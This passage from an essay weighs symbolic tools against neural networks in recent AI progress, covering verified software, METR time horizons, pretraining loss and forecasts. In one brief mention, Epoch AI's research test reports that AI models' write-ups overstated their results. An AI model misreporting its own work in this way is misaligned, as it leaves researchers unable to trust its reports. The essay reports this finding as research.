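3. Claude stated its main properties as theorems and proved them.
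4. It began a faster version, to be followed by a proof that the two are equivalent. This was unfinished in February.

The main theorem is that compressing any data of less than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level. The size limit comes from the proof, not from compression itself. Claude needed some bound on the number of steps to complete the proof and chose one that was large enough.

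The theorem would also be true of a "compressor" that leaves the data unchanged, because it doesn't require the output to be smaller or to be in a format that other programs can read. The tests in the second step do provide evidence about the format.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes a later search for faults in lean-zip. A programmer removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know any of the code had been proved correct, and told it to look for faults. Claude used fuzzing, which feeds a program enormous numbers of altered inputs to try to make it crash. After more than 105 million runs over about 19 hours, it had found no memory errors in the proved code, but two faults in code the proofs didn't cover.

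The first was in the part that opens ZIP archives, for which lean-zip has no theorems. An archive records the size of its contents, and the program reserved that much memory without checking that figure against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded content size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The second was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n. A 64-bit computer counts up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then starts again at zero, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The program then reads a file into those 23 bytes with no effective limit on how much it writes. The proofs describe what the Lean code means on an ideal machine and assume that the runtime behaves accordingly. The fault that Trail of Bits exploited in September to produce its false proof of Fermat's Last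 Theorem was also in compiled code outside the kernel.

Even so, the proved part did well by the standards of the field. The C version of zlib is one of the most widely used libraries, and its maintainers still find memory errors in it. One recent fix in zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* concerns a function that could write up to 8 megabytes beyond a 32-kilobyte space. The fault was present in every release from 1.2.8, which dates from 2013, to 1.3.2.

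Proofs can also expose faults in code that people have used for years. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) had agents prove 22 theorems about the original C code of part of another compression library. In doing so, they found an operation on empty input whose result the C language doesn't define. Their theorems hold only if the surrounding code meets certain conditions, which someone has to check separately.

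De Moura concludes from lean-zip that AI's ability is no longer the obstacle to verified software, and that the quality of the proof platform now matters most. One small experiment supports the second point. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), coding agents moved CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, from the proof assistant Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The first version of CompCert had taken about three person-years. An agent then had 24 hours to improve each version. Programs compiled with its Lean candidate took 11.7 percent less time to run, compared with 2.3 percent less for its Rocq candidate. The agent had the same budget in both cases, so the symbolic environment seems to have made the difference, though one candidate from each is weak evidence.

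### Writing down what is wanted

An easy way to specify some software is to write a slow program that is obviously right and ask for a fast one that always gives the same result. In an example from his slides *Lean* (2026), de Moura's specification was a three-line program he wrote to apply a function to every item in a tree. An AI working without supervision turned it into a version that can't run out of stack space on a deep tree and proved the two equivalent, in about 70 lines. De Moura says that deciding whether a specification means what its author intended "remains the human job".

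Three lines of code are easy to read, but the rules that people live by are written in ordinary language. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, tested how far a symbolic rule engine helps with such rules. A language model first extracts facts from a text, and the engine then applies an expert's rule to them. In the ablation, the model makes the final decision itself from the same facts. The scores are averages over eleven models, on a measure (F1) that penalises both false alarms and missed cases:

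| Task | Examples in the prompt only | Facts, then the model decides | Facts, then the rule engine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical-trial eligibility | 70.8 | 54.6 | 74.5 |
| Legal hearsay | 73.2 | 75.2 | 75.9 |

On trial eligibility, the engine added 19.9 points. A typical question is whether a trial that excludes people with claustrophobia also excludes those with an irrational fear of confined spaces. But one of the facts the model extracts is whether the statement follows from the trial's criteria, which is nearly the whole question. The engine only has to check that the conditions hold.

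The engine's gain is large mostly because the version without it performs poorly. Without the engine, the model has to decide again from its own list of facts, and it did much worse this way than when simply shown a few examples. DeepSeek v3.2, for example, fell from 62.2 to 8.2. The full system scored only 3.6 points higher than ordinary prompting on this task, which isn't statistically significant with 94 questions. An ablation can exaggerate a part's contribution if the rest of the system was built around that part.

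Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made out of court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. A witness's report that her friend said Tom was in town is hearsay if the aim is to prove that Tom was in town. If Arthur said something in English and the aim is to prove that he knows English, it is not hearsay. The hard part is deciding what the statement is supposed to prove. The engine can only apply the rule to the model's answer to that question, even if the answer is wrong.

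Sadowski and Chudziak also tested their system on diagnosing respiratory infections, a task for which no adequate rule exists. The system with the rule engine scored 14.5, while a model that had only seen some examples scored 97.9. The model extracted the symptoms correctly, but the same symptoms fit several illnesses, and telling them apart depends on how common each combination is.

### Guaranteed safe AI

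The most ambitious proposal for proofs of this kind is to apply them to what AI systems do in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

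Suppose an AI controls a patient's insulin pump. The world model would be a set of equations that predict blood sugar from doses, meals and exercise. The specification might be that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar stays below one in a million per day. Before the pump delivered a dose, the verifier would have to prove that the dose keeps the risk below that limit. The AI that chooses the doses could be a neural network that nobody understands, because the guarantee wouldn't depend on trusting it.

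Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that such a proof covers only the equations, which the patient's body may not follow. If the equations leave out an illness that changes how the body absorbs insulin, the proof is still valid but the patient is in danger. For larger threats, such as an AI that helps someone design a pathogen, no existing model of biology and human behaviour is nearly detailed enough.

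Dalrymple and colleagues allow for uncertainty by letting the world model include several possible sets of equations and letting the guarantee be a probability. This makes the proposal more realistic, but someone still has to justify the list of equations and their probabilities with evidence. The objection seems to me decisive against guarantees for open-ended situations but much weaker for narrow ones, such as the pump, where doctors have measured the relevant quantities for decades.

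Since then, engineers have mostly built the verifier, and mostly for software, where the definition of the programming language can serve as the world model. Microsoft is verifying its cryptographic library SymCrypt with Lean. A presentation from Lean (2026) quotes Son Ho, who works on the project, as saying that the team verifies code faster than it can write it. Researchers in Singapore used 39,000 lines of Lean definitions and proofs to verify the part of the smart-contract language Move that prevents unsafe data sharing. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but people still had to supply new proof strategies.

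Even these projects rely on assumptions about the world outside the proof. Google engineers are developing a tool called Anneal for the `unsafe` sections of Rust programs, which account for about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software. Programmers write a Lean specification next to the code, and an AI agent can supply the proof. When Lean can't analyze the inside of an operation, the programmers state what it does as an axiom. A wrong axiom would undermine the guarantee, just as a wrong equation for blood sugar would.

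## What the question changes in forecasts of AI progress

Most forecasts of AI progress extend a past trend. Symbolic tools produced part of that trend, and whether this matters for the forecast depends on what the forecaster measured.

Some forecasters extrapolate computing power and pretraining loss, assuming that a given fall in loss will keep bringing a similar gain in reasoning. If interpreters and checkers produced most of the past gains, then loss and reasoning ability only happened to improve during the same years, and lower loss alone won't bring the next gains.

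Other forecasters extrapolate the performance of whole systems, including their tools. They don't need to know how much each part contributes, but they must assume that every source of improvement will keep producing gains. A tool that raises performance only once, when developers first connect it, would break that assumption.

The newest forecasts start from how much AI already speeds up AI research. They depend on the speed-up spreading from engineering to decisions such as which experiment to run. If the gains came from programs that check AI's output, the speed-up should stall at work that no program can check.

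### A gain that comes only once

Suppose that over 20 months the longest task an AI can usually finish grows from 15 minutes to 4 hours. That is 16-fold growth, or four doublings at 5 months each. Now suppose that during this time developers connected the AI to an interpreter and a test suite, which alone quadrupled the length. Everything else then accounts for the other 4-fold growth, or two doublings at 10 months each. Developers can't get the same gain by connecting the same tools again, so at this slower rate the next 20 months should bring tasks of 16 hours, rather than the 64 hours someone would expect from extending the original trend.

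If the tools keep improving at the old pace, though, the trend stands. Suppose that improvements to the network alone would double the task length every N months, and improvements to the tools alone would double it every T months. If the two gains multiply, the length doubles every D months, where

1/D = 1/N + 1/T

In the example, 1/5 = 1/10 + 1/10. If the tools later improve half as fast, T rises to 20 months and D to about 6.7 months, which is a fairly mild slowdown.

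The difference matters more in longer forecasts. Going from 4 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes nine doublings. That is just under four years at 5 months per doubling, and seven and a half years at 10 months.

If tools account for most of the recent gains, growth should flatten once developers have adopted them, and better pretraining should matter little. Progress should also be fast where a program can check the answers and slow elsewhere.

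### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known trend for whole systems comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. It measures the time horizon, which is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes with a given probability. METR estimates how long each task in its collection takes a person, has the AI attempt the tasks with tools, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

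P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P(t) is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance is one half. If b is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of h.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates from 228 tasks:

| Model | 50 percent horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
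|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole record, which starts in 2019. It doubled every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Growth sped up in the years when developers were connecting models to interpreters and building agent harnesses. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that models METR tested in early 2026 continued the fast trend.

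This is evidence against the prediction that progress would flatten, at least up to that spring. The tools may well have kept improving too, but then their contribution is no longer a reason to expect slower progress.

The exact rates are less certain than they look. METR's previous set of tasks gave doubling times of 165 days from 2023 and 109 from 2024, so changing the tasks alone made progress look about 20 percent faster. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. The newest models also failed few of the tasks, which makes their horizons hard to measure precisely. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's measurements were getting harder to make.

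METR was replacing its own evaluation software with a program called Inspect, so it also tested whether the choice of harness mattered. On the new tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes in the old software and 5 in Inspect, Claude Sonnet 3.7's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119. The comparison shows that changing the harness can affect the horizon far less than changing the model. It doesn't measure what tools add, because the models could call tools in both programs.

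The prediction better fits the results of a test with few tools. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures of ability and generally found it around the time that reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML V2, a programming test on which progress continued in a straight line. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. This is the result one would expect if tools caused the acceleration elsewhere. Epoch AI suggests another explanation, that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of task. In either case, the models kept improving at the old rate without the tools, so tools can't account for all of the progress.

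### Pretraining loss since 2022

Loss is a more direct test, because measuring it involves no tools. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its base models, the networks before reinforcement learning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the many methods developers add are "mostly *harnessing*" intelligence that comes from pretraining. This is nearly the opposite of Marcus's view.

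According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The changes look small because loss is a logarithm. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the right next token a probability of about 40 percent (e^−0.91), and 0.76 means about 47 percent. Over 100 tokens, the model at 0.76 gives the actual text about 3 million times as much probability as GPT-4 does.

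Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.70 to 0.68. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one.

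The slow period seems to support the prediction that pretraining matters little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Yet GPT-5 has a time horizon about 60 times as long as GPT-4's. GPT-4o and o3 provide a cleaner comparison. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that they had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Using the same tasks and software for both models, METR measured time horizons of 5 minutes for GPT-4o and 119 minutes for o3.

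So something other than pretraining made a very large difference. It probably wasn't a new tool, since METR tested both models in the same software. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering. If it used automatic checkers for this, as DeepSeek did with R1, they explain part of the improvement. These years show that ability can grow without better pretraining, but we can't tell from them what better pretraining would have achieved, because OpenAI had so little of it.

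The months since February 2026 are a better test, and the results are mixed. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 that December, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026. Scores rose about one point a month before the drop in loss began and only slightly faster in the first weeks after it. If pretraining were the main source of ability, a sevenfold acceleration in the drop in loss should soon show up clearly in such an index.

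Researchers at METR were still trying to explain the mismatch in December. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises their hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. A model may predict text better than its predecessor but benefit less from a long chain of reasoning, so its test scores would rise less than expected from its loss. METR presents this as a preliminary idea.

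The timing of OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics, however, is evidence for pretraining. They came with its lowest pretraining losses, while Lean and Python had been available for years. This evidence is not conclusive, since OpenAI may also have improved its reinforcement learning and used more computation per problem in the same months.

### Is the new rate a catch-up?

A fall in loss can also be a one-off gain. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model that appeared around March 2026, at the bend in the curve, as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI quickly applied known improvements and used computing power it already had. Once OpenAI has caught up, the loss should fall more slowly again.

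If gw is right, extending the new line is the same mistake as extending the 5-month doubling time in the invented example, except that the one-off gain is in the network. A forecaster therefore has to ask whether a gain can be repeated, whichever part of the system it came from. The same concern applies to reinforcement learning, because developers can increase its computing budget very quickly while it is small compared with pretraining's, but once the two are similar, the growth of total spending limits both.

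The data also have weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, but the old system divides it into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 950. If the first model has a loss of 0.91 per token, the second has a loss of 0.96, because the same total is spread over fewer tokens. An uncorrected change could therefore hide some progress in the slow period. OpenAI also says its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

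The weak link between loss and ability also matters for policy. Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's losses in reply. He is open to shared measures but notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would give companies a reason to improve their models through reinforcement learning instead. GPT-4o and o3 would have been on the same side of almost any limit on loss alone.

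### Where answers are easy to check

The prediction that progress depends on checking fits mathematics well. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier single-year record was four.

Counterexamples made up only about a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21 percent, in OpenAI's October release. Most of the results are general proofs, which require a long argument before there is anything to check. A counterexample is often the easiest kind of result to check, because a program may be able to test it directly, as with the factors of 8,051. If AI succeeded mainly by guessing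 until a checker accepted something, most of its results should therefore be counterexamples.

The effect of checking is clearer in software. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how a researcher there gave agents two programming projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. With an hour or two of initial guidance and some reminders to keep going, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. They wrote their own tests and benchmarks and worked to improve the results, so they could usually recover from a bad decision.

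The researcher estimates that the 50 percent horizon on such tasks, which are easy to check and require no new ideas, is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, it is a third to a half as long as on METR's. The horizons for these two kinds of work therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or between five and six doublings. At 89 days per doubling, the ordinary work would trail the easily checked work by almost a year and a half if both improve equally fast.

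Each doubling of the length of task an agent can complete may be easier than the last, because an agent that can spot and repair every mistake can keep working on a task of any length. The researcher thinks this has already begun for easily checked software. Judgement about less clear-cut matters, often called taste, was improving much more slowly than general skill at agentic work.

The researcher also separates what a checker adds in training from what it adds while the agent works. The researcher thinks the gap between tasks that agents can check themselves and tasks that only developers can readily check is much larger than the gap between those developer-checked tasks and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. This favours the view that symbolic tools contribute a lot, since tests the agent can run as it works seem to matter more than the same checks in training. However, this is one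 experienced user's impression rather than a measured result.

Test results can also overstate how good the work is. METR's *Notes* includes a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of recent agents' fixes that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

AI has done worse at open-ended research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, describes a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. They could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and their write-ups overstated the results. That July, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis and colleagues described agents working on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the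 researchers who had done the original work rejected both results.

Epoch AI's task doesn't fit neatly on the uncheckable side, because an experiment can measure how much a training method helps. But checking took a lot of resources, and the models lacked good ideas to check. A checker is evidently not enough when right guesses are rare, since the Redwood researcher saw the same lack of good ideas on an AI research task that took few resources to check. The agents made at most a little over a week's progress on that task, compared with months on ordinary software, because they were poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue.

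Progress is therefore faster where checking is easy, as predicted, but this doesn't show that symbolic parts deserve most of the credit. People who credit the network expect the same pattern, because reinforcement learning works best with reliable rewards. They would also point out that so many old mathematical problems became solvable in 2026 because of a new network, not a new checker.

### The record of past forecasts

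Todd (2026) scored forecasts about the last 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and concludes that most forecasters expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, missed by the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

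Todd acknowledges his own forecasting errors. In March 2025 he predicted that models would score 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They had reached 94 percent by September. He was more accurate about the causes, predicting that pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation at the time of use and agent scaffolding (another term for the harness) would all keep driving progress. He gave symbolic parts a role in his forecast and still expected fast progress, so the two views are compatible.

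Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known public predictions. By August it had settled five and counted four as missed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The one correct prediction was of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, where answers are unusually easy to grade. Five predictions chosen for being prominent are too few for a success rate to mean much.

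The AI Futures Project provides a better test of the optimists because it made many numerical predictions at once. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes progress leading to superintelligence in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted, which they later revised to roughly 75 percent. At those rates, the progress the scenario expected in a year took 16 to 18 months. The scenario overestimated the pace of progress, but most other forecasts underestimated it by a larger margin.

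The sceptics of scaling are harder to score, because many of their best-known claims are about what language models can't do and come without a date. The claims that models can't plan and can't check their own work were true of the models of the time but not of later ones. In July 2025 Marcus claimed that pure scaling had reached diminishing returns. He was largely right about the period before that, since OpenAI's pretraining losses, which he couldn't have seen, show little progress after GPT-4 apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5. But his claim didn't hold for the next year, when loss fell much faster and scores without tools kept rising.

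In November 2024 Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, said that Meta was "kind of a dying company" and that the big technology companies no longer knew how to grow. According to danluu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Meta's revenue rose 22 percent in 2025 and was up 30 percent in the first half of 2026. These were forecasts about business, so we can learn little from their failure about neural networks or symbolic tools.

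### What the newest forecasts extrapolate

During 2026 the AI Futures Project changed what it extrapolates. In April, its forecasts still relied mainly on METR's time horizons, which Daniel Kokotajlo assumed were doubling every 4 months. He had thought an AI would need an 80 percent horizon of three years to replace a company's software engineers, and he lowered that to one year. At the assumed rate, AI would reach the lower threshold 1.6 doublings, or about six months, sooner. By August, the forecasters were looking for an alternative. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be.

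They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work, and assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. For example, if engineers now work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, the next three doublings bring them to 2, 3 and 5 times as fast. Uplift measures the combined effect of the model, its tools and its harness, so the forecast doesn't have to separate their contributions.

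In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecast dates much earlier, mainly because METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) therefore estimates that AI is speeding up progress 1.7 times, which agrees with 2^0.8. METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, for which the same calculation gives a speed-up due to AI of 1.2 to 2.4 times.

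Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. They now forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI, and they call such a system a Superhuman AI Researcher. Their methods give these dates:

| What they extrapolate | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
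| Self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of each research task AI does | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods depend on the same evidence about one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Outsiders also can't examine much of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

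The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival interpretation in a recent comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later, AI's help with research needn't be the cause. Anthropic's progress would then continue at the new speed, whereas acceleration caused by AI doing research should lead to further acceleration. METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist couldn't, but it was also uncertain.

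The AI Futures forecasts account for research that no program can check mainly through research taste, roughly the ability to choose experiments well and so get more progress from each. The forecasters model it as rising with general AI progress. In the median run of their full model that matches the speed-up, AI's taste had reached that of a median human researcher by September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the weak results on open-ended research, although Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested only a few models on a few problems. The November update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would include much work that can't be checked automatically.

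The Redwood researcher put much more weight on the difference between checkable and uncheckable work. In March 2026 he thought that AI, at the rate it was then improving, was at least several years from matching the best human researchers' taste. He estimated a slightly under 30 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. But he thought that in fields that don't use reinforcement learning heavily, taste comes mostly from pretraining, and that unusually fast pretraining progress in 2026 might remove this obstacle. If he is right, the recent fall in loss matters most for the work that symbolic checkers can't verify.
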